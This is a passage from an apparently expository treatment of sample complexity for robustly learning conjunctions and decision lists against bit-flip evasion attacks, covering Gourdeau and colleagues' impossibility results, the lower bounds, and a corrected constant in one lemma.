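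In the example the left side is 1, so every h has robust risk at least 1/2 for at least one of the two targets. The learner receives the same sample in both cases and returns the same h, so on every sample it fails for at least one target. Its two failure probabilities add up to at least 1, so for one of the targets it has robust risk at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. This holds for any sample size. If the learner makes random choices, the same argument applies to each outcome of those choices.

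In this argument, the target on which a learner fails depends on the learner. For example, a learner that always returns x1 does perfectly when the target is x1 but fails when the target is x2.

### The proof for every non-trivial class

Any non-trivial class contains two different rules c1 and c2 that agree on some string. (Two rules that agree nowhere are negations of each other, and three different rules can't all be negations of one another.) We can walk from a string where c1 and c2 agree to one where they disagree by changing one bit at a time. If z is the last string before the first disagreement, then c1(z) = c2(z), and flipping one bit of z gives a string where the rules disagree. For example, if c1 = x1 and c2 = x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3, we can walk from 000 through 010 to 110. The rules agree on the first two strings and disagree on 110, so z = 010.

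The proof works even if the distribution puts all its probability on z. The sample then consists of copies of z with the same label, the two rules disagree on a string one flip away from z, and the triangle inequality completes the proof. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) puts all the probability on the all-zeros string to show that monotone conjunctions remain unlearnable even if the learner can ask about nearby strings, as long as the attacker can flip more bits than the learner's queries can.

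Gourdeau and colleagues use a distribution that gives every string positive probability, which is a more natural test for a learner than a distribution on a single string. Let I be the set of variables that affect c1 or c2. Each variable in I independently agrees with z with probability 1 − η, for some small η, and the remaining bits are fair coin flips.

- A random example agrees with z on all of I with probability at least 1 − nη, and c1 and c2 then give it the same label. They agree on all m examples with probability at least 1 − mnη.
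- From any such example, flipping the same bit as before separates the rules. So R^E_1(c1, c2) is at least 1 − nη.

Gourdeau and colleagues let η shrink faster than 1 over any polynomial in n. For a given sample size m, a simpler choice is η = 1/(100mn). The two target rules then agree on the whole sample with probability at least 0.99, and their robust risk against each other is at least 0.99. For at least one of these targets, the learner has robust risk at least 0.495 with probability at least 0.495.

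We can choose η after m because a distribution-free guarantee must use a sample size that doesn't depend on the distribution. The two-rule argument doesn't require m to be polynomial, so even exponentially many examples would not help. It also works for other input spaces, such as vectors of real numbers.

For example, suppose the rules are again x1 and x2, z is the all-ones string, and η is one in a million. Each of the two bits is 0 with probability one in a million, independently of the other. The rules can differ on an example only if at least one of these bits is 0, which has probability at most two in a million. With 1,000 examples, the probability of seeing any difference is at most 0.2%. But the attacker can change any input to one where the rules disagree, so for one of the two targets the learner has robust risk at least 1/2 with probability at least 0.499.

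We would need about 350,000 examples for a 50% chance of seeing a difference. Even with a million examples, the chance falls back to 0.2% if the distribution is instead one where each bit is 0 only once in a billion examples.

### Where the usual proof breaks down

The proof of the ordinary sample bound starts from the fact that a rule with risk above ε gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − ε. This step fails for robust risk, which also counts errors on strings within the attacker's reach, so a rule can have high robust risk and still get almost every random example right. In the numerical example, x2 has robust risk 1 against the target x1, but it is wrong on a random example with probability of only about two in a million.

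The rest of the proof depends on this step, so a small class is not necessarily robustly learnable. For a class of two rules, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the ordinary bound is only 53 examples. For the same reason, Gourdeau and colleagues note that they cannot use the VC dimension to show that a class is robustly learnable in the exact-in-the-ball sense.

More computing power doesn't help. If two targets produce the same labelled sample, any procedure gives the same output for both, however long it runs. Knowing the distribution wouldn't help either, since it is the same for both targets.

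In a footnote, Gourdeau and colleagues limit their claim to learners whose operations are computable. They cite a result of Bubeck and colleagues that minimizing the robust loss on a polynomial-size sample is enough for robust learning. But a learner can't evaluate the exact-in-the-ball loss from a labelled sample alone. On the hypercube, the two-target argument applies to any learner, computable or not, that has only such a sample, so the restriction seems unnecessary here.

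### Why the other risk escapes

Montasser, Hanneke and Shaeiri prove guarantees for the constant-in-the-ball risk that hold under every distribution. Their theorems don't contradict this one, because that risk compares the learned rule's predictions with the label of the original input. When x1 and x2 are always equal, both targets give every original input the same label. Any rule therefore has the same risk for both targets, and the learner doesn't need to find out which one is correct.

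The guarantees also require different levels of risk. The attacker can reach the same string starting with 01 from an input that starts with 00 and from one that starts with 11, as long as the other bits match. Any output on that string is wrong for one of the two original inputs. So every rule has a constant-in-the-ball risk of at least 1/2 in this example, and a constant rule achieves 1/2. If the class is all 1-decision lists, which include the constant rules, Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner only has to come close to 1/2. Under the exact-in-the-ball risk, the target has risk 0, so a robust learner has to get close to 0.

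### Are these distributions contrived?

Gourdeau calls the distribution in the proof "badly-behaved, and quite unnatural" and gives a reason to discount the example with two equal bits. If one feature is an exact copy of another, an input on which they differ may not represent anything, and it may be unfair to require the right answer there. It is also unclear how to measure robustness in such a case.

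The strength of this objection depends on what the bits describe. If two bits record the same measurement, an input on which they disagree describes nothing real. But suppose "free" and "prize" have always appeared together in a mail stream, and a sender drops "prize". The result is still a real email that either is or isn't spam. The filter cannot determine from the training data which word mattered, and the sender has an incentive to try a combination that is absent from that data.

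Situations like the version with full support can arise in real text, where many words are rare. If we exchange 0 and 1 in the numerical example, x1 and x2 can record the presence of two words that each appear in one email in a million. Suppose mail is spam exactly when it contains the first word. With probability at least 99.8%, a sample of 1,000 emails contains neither word, so the filter cannot learn which of them matters. A spammer can then add the first word to any message, which makes the correct label 1.

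Letting the distribution depend on the sample size is artificial. A real mail stream has fixed word frequencies, so with enough mail the filter would eventually encounter both words. However, ordinary PAC learning also allows this dependence and still succeeds.

A proposition in the 2019 version shows how demanding the exact-in-the-ball guarantee can be. If h is wrong on a string s, its robust risk is at least the probability of the ball B_ρ(s). When inputs have two bits that are always equal, the ball of radius 1 around 01 contains both 00 and 11, so it has probability 1. A single error on 01 gives robust risk 1, even though 01 never occurs. Under the uniform distribution on 1,000 bits, by contrast, a ball of radius ten has probability of about 2.5 × 10^(−278), so a single error adds almost nothing to the robust risk, and a learner can have small robust risk without identifying the target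 exactly.

The theorem rules out only guarantees that hold under all distributions. Parities, for instance, are a non-trivial class that a learner can still identify exactly under log-Lipschitz distributions. Gourdeau and colleagues nevertheless suggest that requiring a classifier to be correct in an entire ball may be "asking for too much". In 2021 they wrote that little was known about assumptions weaker than log-Lipschitz but stronger than allowing all distributions, and suggested that algorithms that request labels in specific parts of the input space might make progress there.

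## How fast does the number of examples grow with the budget?

The impossibility proof relied on distributions under which two rules almost never differ on a random example. The uniform distribution gives every string the same probability, but two rules can still be hard to tell apart if both almost always output 0, as long conjunctions do. For example, a conjunction of 20 variables outputs 1 on about one random string in a million.

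In 2019, Gourdeau and colleagues proved that polynomially many examples are not enough to learn monotone conjunctions ρ-robustly under the uniform distribution if the budget ρ(n) grows faster than log n. This result gives no number of examples for a particular budget. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) proves that for every constant κ below 2 and all large enough n, a ρ-robust learner needs at least 2^(κρ) examples. Both theorems hold even if the learner knows that the distribution is uniform and has unlimited computing time.

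### Two conjunctions with no variable in common

Both proofs use the same kind of pair, in which c1 is the conjunction of the first 2ρ variables and c2 is the conjunction of the next 2ρ. This requires n to be at least 4ρ.

A random string makes c1 true with probability 2^(−2ρ), and the same holds for c2. These events are independent because the two rules share no variables. The probability that both rules output 0 on all m examples is therefore

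(1 − 2^(−2ρ))^(2m).

This probability is at least 1/2 as long as m is at most about 0.35 × 4^ρ. If the event happens, every label in the sample is 0 under either target rule, so the learner returns the same hypothesis h for both.

The attacker can still separate the two rules on many inputs. A random string has at least ρ ones among the 2ρ variables of c2 with probability slightly above 1/2. The attacker can then turn the remaining zeros into ones with at most ρ flips, which makes c2 true. These flips don't touch the variables of c1, so if c1 was false before the attack, it is still false. Hence

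R^E_ρ(c1, c2) ≥ (1 − 2^(−2ρ))/2,

which is close to one half. This bound counts only the attacks that make c2 true, but the attacker can equally well aim at c1. The attack fails only if the string has fewer than ρ ones among the variables of c1 and also fewer than ρ among those of c2, and the probability of this is below 1/4. So the robust risk of the two rules against each other is actually above 3/4 for every ρ.

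By the triangle inequality for robust risk, the risks of h against c1 and against c2 add up to at least R^E_ρ(c1, c2). Suppose a fair coin flip decides which of the two rules is the target. The learner's expected robust risk is then at least

1/2 × 1/2 × R^E_ρ(c1, c2),

where one factor of 1/2 is the chance of a sample with no positive label and the other comes from averaging over the two targets. Gourdeau and colleagues use 5/12 as a lower bound for R^E_ρ(c1, c2) and obtain 5/48, or about 0.104. For at least one of the two targets, the expected robust risk must be at least this large. A learner that achieves robust risk below ε with probability above 1 − δ has an expected robust risk of at most ε + δ, so the argument rules out ε = δ = 0.05, for example. Using 3/4 instead of 5/12 raises the expected risk to 3/16, or about 0.19.

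The theorem requires κ < 2 only because of the constant 0.35. 2^(κρ) stays below 0.35 × 4^ρ when (2 − κ)ρ is at least about 1.53. A budget of two flips is enough for κ = 1, six for κ = 1.7 and 16 for κ = 1.9. The budget therefore has to be large enough for the chosen κ, while n only has to be at least four times the budget. So Gourdeau states the theorem for large constant budgets as well as growing ones.

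### Ten flips and a thousand bits

In the running example, n = 1,000 and ρ = 10, so c1 is the conjunction of x1 to x20 and c2 is the conjunction of x21 to x40. A sample of about 363,000 examples has an even chance of containing none that either rule labels positive. The robust risk of the two rules against each other is 0.83. After a sample with no positive label, any hypothesis therefore has a robust risk of at least 0.41 against one of them.

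For at least one of the two targets, this failure has probability at least 1/4. So no learner can guarantee a robust error below 0.1 with more than 75% confidence from 363,000 examples. For 99% confidence, the chance that a sample has no positive label must fall below 2%, which takes more than two million examples.

The bound for ordinary learning was about 7,000 examples, and it barely changes between these confidence levels. These particular targets are even easier to learn in the ordinary sense, because the rule that always outputs 0 has a standard risk of 2^(−20) against either of them, and a learner can return it without looking at any data. The rare positive strings matter only because the attacker can change other strings into them.

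Negative examples hardly help to find the target, because on average about 71% of all 20-variable conjunctions output 0 on every string in a sample of 363,000.

| Budget ρ | Variables in each conjunction | Examples that leave an even chance of no positive label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 355 |
| 7 | 14 | 5,700 |
| 8 | 16 | 22,700 |
| 10 | 20 | 363,000 |
| 15 | 30 | 372 million |
| 20 | 40 | 381 billion |

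Each additional flip in the budget multiplies the lower bound on the number of examples by four. For n = 1,000, the bound passes 7,000 at a budget of eight. Ordinary learning of conjunctions needs a number of examples proportional to n. Ignoring constants, Gourdeau says the lower bound grows faster than n once the budget exceeds log √n, which is about five flips for n = 1,000.

### What changes at log n

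If the attacker can flip log n bits, 2^(κρ) equals n^κ, so a robust learner needs nearly n² examples. For a budget of C log n, with C constant, the bound is n^(κC), a polynomial whose degree increases with C. For a budget of (log n)², the bound is n^(κ log n), which grows faster than any polynomial.

The same happens for any budget that grows faster than log n, so the 2022 bound implies the 2019 theorem. The 2019 proof uses asymptotic growth rates directly. If the length of the two conjunctions grows faster than log n, the probability that a random string satisfies either one shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial, so a polynomial-size sample almost never contains a positive example.

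Polynomially many examples are enough for budgets proportional to log n, so log n is the exact threshold. The lower bound quadruples with every flip added to the budget, both below and above the threshold. The threshold is at log n only because the definition of a robust learner requires the number of examples to be polynomial.

### Which classes inherit the bound

A learner for a larger class must also succeed when the target is a monotone conjunction, so the lower bound applies to every class that contains the monotone conjunctions. Decision lists are one such class. Here is how three others express the conjunction of x1 to x20:

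- A decision tree tests the 20 variables one after another and outputs 0 at the first zero.
- A CNF formula uses 20 clauses of one variable each.
- A halfspace, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the bits reaches a threshold, checks whether x1 + ... + x20 ≥ 20.

The bound need not hold for smaller classes, and many individual conjunctions are easy to learn. With the three-word spam rule, a random example is positive and has a 0 in a given irrelevant variable with probability 1/16. When this happens, the elimination algorithm deletes that variable. After 180 examples, the probability that any of the 997 irrelevant variables remains is below 1%. If none remains, the algorithm has found the target exactly, and its robust risk is 0 for every budget.

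Diochnos and colleagues compared short and long targets in an experiment. They ran the elimination algorithm on samples of 7,243 uniformly random 100-bit strings and averaged the results over 500 runs. For targets with one to eight variables, the algorithm always found the exact rule. For targets with 14 to 99 variables, the average error on unaltered inputs was below 0.0001 but not zero, so an attacker could still alter inputs to reach the region where the learned rule is wrong.

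So the lower bound applies to the hardest targets in the class. Someone who knows that only a few features matter can learn from far fewer examples, whatever the attacker's budget.

### What the bound does not track

Gourdeau and colleagues point out that their bound does not depend on the accuracy ε, the test length k of a decision list, or the log-Lipschitz constant α. The same construction gives some idea of how ε and α affect the number of examples needed.

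For a robust error of 0.1, some conjunctions longer than 2ρ need more examples than those of length 2ρ. Suppose the attacker still has ten flips, but c1 and c2 have 27 variables each. The attacker can make either one true on about 12% of inputs, and can make the two disagree on about 23%. By the triangle inequality, any hypothesis then has a robust risk of at least 0.116 against one of them, which is above the target of 0.1. Positive examples are now 128 times rarer than for 20 variables, and a sample of about 46 million has an even chance of containing none under either rule. The running example therefore needs more than 46 million examples for any confidence above 75%. A smaller ε allows even longer conjunctions and so requires more examples.

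The number of examples also depends on the distribution. Suppose each bit is independently 1 with probability 1/4, which is a log-Lipschitz distribution with α = 3. Conjunctions of 13 variables are then enough to defeat the learner. A random string satisfies one of them with probability 4^(−13), and after about 23 million examples there is still an even chance that none has a positive label. With ten flips, the attacker can separate two such conjunctions on 89% of inputs. This distribution is closer than the uniform one to the spam filter example, because most words appear in far fewer than half of all emails.

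This construction shows nothing new about the dependence on k, because it uses only conjunctions, which are already 1-decision lists. It leaves open whether an attacker makes longer tests harder to learn than they already are.

### Lower bounds from concentration of measure

Another approach uses concentration of measure and applies to rules of any form. On the hypercube, almost every string is within a moderate distance of any set that is not too small. So if the error region has a noticeable probability, an attacker who can flip enough bits can reach it from almost any string.

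In 2018, Diochnos and colleagues used an isoperimetric inequality from Harper and Nigmatullin to bound robust risk from below under the uniform distribution. Hamming balls have the smallest ρ-expansion among all sets with the same number of strings, so a rule's robust risk is at least as large as it would be if its error region were a Hamming ball of the same probability.

For n = 1,000, we can take the ball around the all-zeros string, which contains the strings with few ones. A random string has 500 ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 15.8, so a ball with probability 0.01 contains the strings with up to about 463 ones. If we expand it by 37 flips, the ball contains all strings with up to 500 ones, which is half of the cube. Hence 37 flips are enough to raise a standard error of 0.01 to a robust error of 1/2, for any learned rule and any target. For large n, this takes about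 1.17√n flips, and twice as many raise the error to 0.99. Diochnos and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker bound for every n, in which 1.52√n flips are enough to reach 1/2.

This statement applies to rules that already have some error, and it doesn't limit how small a learner can make that error. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) uses it in a three-step argument to bound the number of examples.

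1. For a sample of size m, choose two rules in the class that disagree with probability at most 1/(100m), but not much less. With probability at least 0.99, the sample contains no string on which they disagree.
2. The learner then can't tell the two rules apart, so for at least one target its hypothesis has a standard risk of order 1/m with probability above 0.49.
3. By concentration of measure, an attacker with a constant times √(n ln m) flips can raise this risk to 0.99.

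A robust learner must therefore use enough examples to push √(n ln m) above the budget, up to a constant factor. Solving for m gives

m ≥ 2^(Ω(ρ²/n)),

where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. The bound applies even to a learner that only has to achieve a robust error of 0.9 with probability 0.51. This is a much more complete failure than the disjoint conjunctions produce, because the attacker can make the learned rule err on nearly every input.

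But the bound is useful only for much larger budgets. When ρ is below √n, the exponent ρ²/n is less than 1, and the bound rules out nothing. For n = 1,000, √n is about 32, and with ten flips the exponent is 0.1 times a constant. With 100 flips and the constants from the 2018 theorem, the argument gives a lower bound of about a million examples, while disjoint conjunctions give about 5.6 × 10^59. Since ρ²/n is ρ times the fraction of bits the attacker may flip, the two exponents become comparable only when that fraction is a constant.

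The difference comes from the shape of the error region. In the earlier example with a 20-variable target and a learned rule that required all 1,000 variables, ten flips reached the error region from 59% of all inputs. If that region were a ball with the same probability, about 2^(−20), ten flips would expand it to a probability of only about two in 100,000. The attacker has to correct only the zeros among the target's 20 variables, which average ten however large n is, while the distance from a typical string to a small ball grows with √n. The isoperimetric inequality covers every possible error region, so it has to allow for balls.

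Because concentration of measure ignores the form of the rules, it covers situations that disjoint conjunctions do not.

| | Disjoint conjunctions | Concentration of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on examples | 2^(κρ) for every κ < 2 | 2^(Ω(ρ²/n)) |
| Classes | Monotone conjunctions and every class that contains them | Classes with pairs of rules that differ with any chosen small probability, down to 2^(−Θ(n)), up to constant factors |
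| Distributions | Uniform on the hypercube | Product distributions on the hypercube, Gaussian distributions, the uniform distribution on a sphere, and others |
| Budgets that require more than polynomially many examples | Any that grow faster than log n | About √n times a power of log n |

Monotone conjunctions meet the conditions for both methods. The conjunctions of x1 to x_(k−1) and of x1 to x_k differ with probability 2^(−k) under the uniform distribution, so the class has pairs that are close enough for the argument. For real-valued inputs, two halfspaces whose boundaries are at a small angle to each other form such a pair. Diochnos and colleagues prove a stronger result for halfspaces when the inputs are Gaussian and the target passes through the origin with a uniformly random direction. Their lower bound then holds for at least half of all targets, whereas the proof with disjoint conjunctions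 only shows that one hard target exists.

Diochnos and colleagues ended their 2019 paper by asking for the exact budget at which the number of examples stops being polynomial. For monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution, this budget is log n, far below the √n that their method requires.

Neither method applies to parities. Under the uniform distribution, any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all strings, so there are no nearly identical pairs that a sample could fail to distinguish. There are 2^1000 parities on 1,000 variables, as many as there are monotone conjunctions, but 1,010 random examples identify the right parity with probability above 99.9%, and the resulting rule withstands any number of flips.

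## Why does learning succeed against a logarithmic budget?

The lower bound uses conjunctions that are rarely true on a random example but that the attacker can often make true. Shorter conjunctions give the learner more positive examples, and the attacker can rarely make much longer ones true. If the attacker's budget is proportional to log n, the conjunctions that meet both conditions also have length proportional to log n, so the learner sees a positive example once in polynomially many draws.

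In 2019, Gourdeau and colleagues used this observation to prove that monotone conjunctions have a ρ-robust learner under log-Lipschitz distributions whenever the budget is O(log n). Their 2021 journal version extends the result to 1-decision lists. Both proofs use the ordinary learners, the elimination algorithm and Rivest's greedy algorithm, and only increase the number of clean examples.

### Conjunctions under the uniform distribution

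Under the uniform distribution, we can calculate directly how many examples are enough. Let q(d) be the probability that a random string has at most ρ zeros among d given variables:

q(d) = (C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + ... + C(d, ρ)) / 2^d.

This is also the probability that an attacker with ρ flips can make a conjunction of d variables true. For ten flips, q(20) is 0.59, q(27) is 0.124, q(28) is 0.092 and q(40) is 0.001. Let d be the smallest number with q(d) ≤ ε. In the running example, ε = 0.1, so d is 28.

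Suppose the target has at least d variables. The elimination algorithm never deletes a variable of the target, so its hypothesis can err only on strings where the target outputs 1. The attacker must therefore reach such a string to cause an error, which is possible from at most a fraction q(d) of inputs. The robust risk is at most ε for any sample, even an empty one.

Now suppose the target has l variables and l is smaller than d. An irrelevant variable stays in the hypothesis until a positive example has a 0 in that position. A random example does this with probability 2^(−(l+1)), which is at least 2^(−d). After m examples, the probability that a given irrelevant variable remains is at most e^(−m/2^d). There are at most n such variables, so

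m = 2^d ln(n/δ)

examples are enough to delete all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. The hypothesis then equals the target and has robust risk 0 for every budget.

The same algorithm and sample size work for both short and long targets, so the learner does not need to know the target's length. For n = 1,000, ten flips, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the sample-size formula gives about 3.1 billion examples. If the target has 27 variables, the hardest case, about 23 of these examples are positive on average.

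A sample of this size takes up about 390 gigabytes. The elimination algorithm can read it one example at a time and store only the current hypothesis, so the computation is feasible. Getting the labels is the difficult part, because a spam filter would need 3.1 billion correctly labelled emails.

Without an attacker, ρ is 0 and the same calculation gives d = 4 and 185 examples. The ten flips multiply the sample size by 2^24, or about 17 million. (The earlier figure of 7,000 examples for ordinary learning is larger than 185 because it holds under every distribution.)

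For a target with many variables, the guarantee requires very little learning. A conjunction of 40 variables outputs 1 on about one string in a trillion, so a sample of 3.1 billion examples almost certainly contains no positive ones. The algorithm then returns the conjunction of all 1,000 variables, which has robust risk of at most 0.0011 but gives no information about which 40 variables matter. Gourdeau uses long conjunctions to show that robust learning does not require learning the target exactly. With a target of 20 variables, the same hypothesis has robust risk 0.59, so the learner has to delete irrelevant variables, and 24 million examples are enough to delete all of them with 99% confidence.

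### Do the upper and lower bounds match?

Hoeffding's inequality shows how d depends on the budget. A random string has d/2 zeros among d variables on average, and the probability of at most ρ zeros is at most exp(−2(d/2 − ρ)²/d). This is at most ε if d is at least

2ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/ε)) + 2 ln(1/ε).

For the running example, the formula gives 35 after rounding up, compared with the exact value of 28. For a fixed ε, the term 2ρ dominates as the budget grows, so the elimination algorithm needs at most 2^(κρ) ln(n/δ) examples for any κ above 2 and large enough ρ. The lower bound is 2^(κρ) for any κ below 2, so the constant 2 in the exponent is correct.

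The bounds are also fairly close for particular budgets. In the table, the lower bound uses the longest pair of disjoint conjunctions that still rules out a robust error below 0.1.

| Budget ρ | d | Not enough for more than 75% confidence | Enough for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 11,000 | 1.5 million |
| 10 | 28 | 46 million | 3.1 billion |
| 15 | 39 | 95 billion | 6.3 trillion |
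| 20 | 51 | 195 trillion | 26 quadrillion |

The two columns differ by a factor of 66 to 133. Part of this difference comes from the higher confidence in the last column, and part from allowing for each of the 1,000 variables separately.

When the budget is log n, the main factor 2^(2ρ) equals n². The other terms in d add a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n but still matters at realistic sizes. In the running example, d exceeds 2ρ by eight, so these terms multiply the sample size by 256, and ln(n/δ) multiplies it by about another 11.5. Because 2√(ρ ln(1/ε)) ≤ ρ + ln(1/ε), the number of examples is at most 2n³(1/ε)^2.1 ln(n/δ), which is polynomial in both n and 1/ε.

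### Decision lists agree near the top

The calculation depends on the elimination algorithm making errors in only one direction. But a learned decision list can wrongly output either 0 or 1, so Gourdeau and colleagues compare it with the target list test by test.

The first step is to put each list into a minimal form. If a literal appears twice, we can remove the second test, because no string that satisfies it gets that far. If a test is the negation of an earlier one, every string that reaches it satisfies it, so we can replace it with "true" and remove everything below it. After this, all tests before the final "true" use different variables. A string exits a list at the first test it satisfies, and the position of that test is the depth of the exit.

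Let c and h be two 1-decision lists under an α-log-Lipschitz distribution, and let η = 1/(1+α), the smallest probability any single bit value can have. By the depth-agreement lemma, if the standard risk of h is less than η^(2d), the two lists give the same output on every string that exits both within the first d tests.

To prove this, suppose some string exits c at depth i and h at depth j, where i and j are at most d, and the outputs differ. These exits depend only on the variables in the first i tests of c and the first j tests of h. There are at most i + j ≤ 2d such variables. Any string with the same values for these variables exits at the same two places, so h is wrong on it too. These strings have total probability at least η^(2d), so the standard risk is at least η^(2d).

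For example, compare these two lists under the uniform distribution, where η = 1/2:

c: (x1, 0), (x2, 1), (x3, 1), (true, 0)

h: (x2, 1), (x1, 0), (x3, 1), (true, 0)

If x1 = x2 = 1, both lists exit at the first test, where c outputs 0 and h outputs 1. This disagreement requires only two variables to have fixed values, so it occurs on a quarter of all strings. A learned list with standard risk below 1/4 therefore cannot disagree with c in this way.

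Small standard risk thus rules out errors near the top of the lists. To cause an error, the attacker must produce a string that exits at least one of the lists below depth d. Such a string must make the first d tests of that list false, which is the same task as making a long conjunction of d literals true.

### Why the attacker rarely reaches the deeper tests

Under the uniform distribution, q(d) is the probability that the attacker can make d particular tests false. Under other log-Lipschitz distributions, the bits can be correlated, so Gourdeau and colleagues examine the tests one at a time.

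Let Y be the number of the first d tests that are already false on a random input. The attacker succeeds if Y is at least d − ρ, because it can then flip the variables of the remaining tests. Whatever the results of the earlier tests, the next test is false with probability at most 1 − η, because the bits that remain after conditioning still have a log-Lipschitz distribution.

Let Z_k be the number of false tests among the first k, minus k(1 − η). Given everything up to step k, the expected value of Z_{k+1} is at most Z_k, so the sequence is a supermartingale. A gambler's total winnings are also a supermartingale if every game is fair or unfavourable, even if each bet depends on earlier results.

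The sequence starts at 0 and ends at Z_d = Y − d(1 − η). For the attacker to succeed, Z_d must be at least ηd − ρ. If the budget is at most ηd/2, this is at least ηd/2. So the attacker needs a large rise in a sequence that has no tendency to rise. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality bounds the probability of such a rise. For a supermartingale that starts at 0 and changes by at most 1 at each step,

Pr[Z_d ≥ λ] ≤ exp(−λ²/(2d)).

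With λ = ηd/2, the right side is exp(−η²d/8). This is at most ε when d is at least (8/η²) ln(1/ε).

The lemma in the journal version gives the constant as 4, but the last line of its proof uses 8. Gourdeau repeats the mismatch in the thesis. The plain form of the inequality doesn't justify the smaller constant, but a sharper form does. The change at each step is either η or −(1 − η), so its two possible values are exactly 1 apart. Hoeffding's lemma says that a random variable W with mean at most 0, confined to an interval of length 1, satisfies E[e^(sW)] ≤ e^(s²/8) for every s > 0. Applying this to each step in turn gives E[e^(sZ_d)] ≤ e^(s²d/8), and Markov's inequality then gives

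Pr[Z_d ≥ λ] ≤ exp(−sλ + s²d/8).

The bound is smallest at s = 4λ/d, where it equals exp(−2λ²/d). With λ = ηd/2 this is exp(−η²d/2), so d ≥ (2/η²) ln(1/ε) is enough. The lemma is therefore correct, and its constant could be halved again.

We can also bound the probability that at most ρ tests are true without using the supermartingale. Each test is true with probability at least η, whatever the results of the earlier tests. So this probability is no greater than the probability of getting at most ρ heads in d independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability η. That exact binomial probability is an upper bound for every α-log-Lipschitz distribution, and for α = 1 it is q(d).

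The proof for decision lists needs this bound twice, once for the target and once for the learned list. If the attacker can get below depth d in each list with probability at most ε/2, the robust risk is at most ε. Gourdeau and colleagues set the budget to log n and choose

d0 = max{ (2/η) log n, (4/η²) ln(2/ε) }.

The learner then runs Rivest's algorithm on enough examples to get the standard risk below η^(2·d0) with probability at least 1 − δ. For a budget of C log n, the first term becomes (2C/η) log n and the polynomial has a higher degree.

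The depth-agreement lemma applies only if the learned rule is itself a decision list. For rules of arbitrary form, the robust risk can be 1 even when the standard risk is tiny. With 1,000-bit inputs, one can prove by choosing strings at random that some set with total probability of about 2.6 × 10^(−21) contains a string within ten flips of every input. A rule that is wrong exactly on this set has robust risk 1 under the uniform distribution. The set is so irregular that no two decision lists could disagree only on it.

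### What "polynomial" conceals

In the running example, η = 1/2. The first term in d0 is 40, since ten flips are about log 1,000, and the second is 16 ln 20, or about 48. The theorem therefore requires a standard error of about 2^(−96), or 1.3 × 10^(−29), to guarantee a robust error of 0.1. The sample bound for finite classes is then about 10^33 examples, compared with 154,000 for a standard error of 0.1.

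This bound is still polynomial. Under the uniform distribution, η^(−2·d0) is the larger of n^8 and about (2/ε)^22, and the logarithm of the number of decision lists contributes another factor of about n log n. The second term determines d0 here, so halving ε multiplies the bound by almost five million. In the direct calculation for conjunctions, halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 raises d from 28 to 30 and multiplies the number of examples by only four.

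For n = 1,000, the theorem is weaker than a simple counting argument that applies to any rule. Under the uniform distribution, the robust risk is at most the standard risk times the number of strings in a Hamming ball, because each wrong string can be reached from only that many inputs. With ten flips, a ball has 2.7 × 10^23 strings, so a standard risk of 2^(−82) guarantees a robust risk below 0.1. When the budget is log n, the ball grows faster than any polynomial in n, so the theorem does better once n is large enough. For n = 10,000 and 13 flips, the theorem requires a standard risk of 2^(−104), while the counting argument requires about 2^(−144).

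The theorem for conjunctions is also loose. In Gourdeau's proof, the boundary between short and long targets is the larger of (2/η) log n and (8/η²) ln(1/ε). For the running example, the boundary is about 74 variables instead of 28, and the sample size is 3.5 × 10^23 instead of 3.1 billion. The algorithm is the same in both calculations. The proof has to cover every log-Lipschitz distribution, but most of the difference comes from how it bounds the attacker's chance of success.

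Under the uniform distribution, the decision-list result of Gourdeau and colleagues covers budgets up to (log r)/8 if the learner has r examples, so it needs about 2^(8ρ) examples for a budget of ρ. This is far above the lower bound of nearly 2^(2ρ). Using the exact binomial probability halves the exponent 8ρ. In the running example, q(30) is 0.049, just below ε/2, so the lists only need to agree down to depth 30, which requires a standard risk below 2^(−60).

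The remaining excess comes from the depth-agreement lemma, which allows for 2d separate variables in every disagreement. We can count the variables in each disagreement instead. For each pair of depths (i, j) at which the two lists give different outputs, the strings that exit there form a conjunction, unless no string exits at both places. If the standard risk is below 2^(−46), each of these conjunctions must have at least 47 literals. The attacker can then cause an error in two ways:

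- It can make both lists exit within the first 35 tests with different outputs. There are at most 35², or 1,225, pairs of depths, and for each one the attacker can satisfy the conjunction with probability at most q(47), or 0.00005. Together these pairs contribute at most 0.060.
- It can get below depth 35 in one of the lists. This has probability at most 2q(35), or 0.017.

The robust risk is therefore at most 0.077. The table compares these ways of bounding it for decision lists with n = 1,000, ten flips and a target robust error of 0.1. Each row's number of examples comes from the sample bound for finite classes.

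| Argument | Standard risk required | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem with constant 8, as in its proof | 2^(−192) | 10^62 |
| Theorem with constant 4, as stated | 2^(−96) | 1.2 × 10^33 |
| Counting the strings in a ball | 2^(−82) | 7 × 10^28 |
| Theorem with constant 2 | 2^(−80) | 1.9 × 10^28 |
| Exact binomial probability | 2^(−60) | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| Counting pairs of depths | 2^(−46) | 1.1 × 10^18 |

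For large budgets, the number of pairs grows only as ρ², so it adds little to the required length of each conjunction. It is then enough for the standard risk to be 2^(−2ρ) divided by a factor that grows more slowly than any exponential in ρ. The constant in the exponent is 2, as it is for conjunctions.

But for decision lists, the sample bound also includes the factor of about n log n. With a budget of log n, the upper bound is slightly more than n³, while the lower bound is nearly n². The lower bound uses only conjunctions, so it cannot show whether decision lists need the extra examples.

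## Do longer decision lists and other rules behave the same way?

A spam filter may need tests such as "contains 'free' but not 'invoice'", which a 1-decision list cannot use. In 2021, Gourdeau and colleagues proved that 2-decision lists and monotone k-decision lists, whose tests contain no negations, can also be learned robustly against log n flips under log-Lipschitz distributions. In 2022, they proved the same for k-decision lists with any fixed k. The threshold stays at log n because each of these classes includes either all monotone conjunctions or all conjunctions of negated variables, which are just as hard to learn under the uniform distribution. The number of examples grows much faster with the budget, at least in the proofs.

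### One flip changes thousands of derived features

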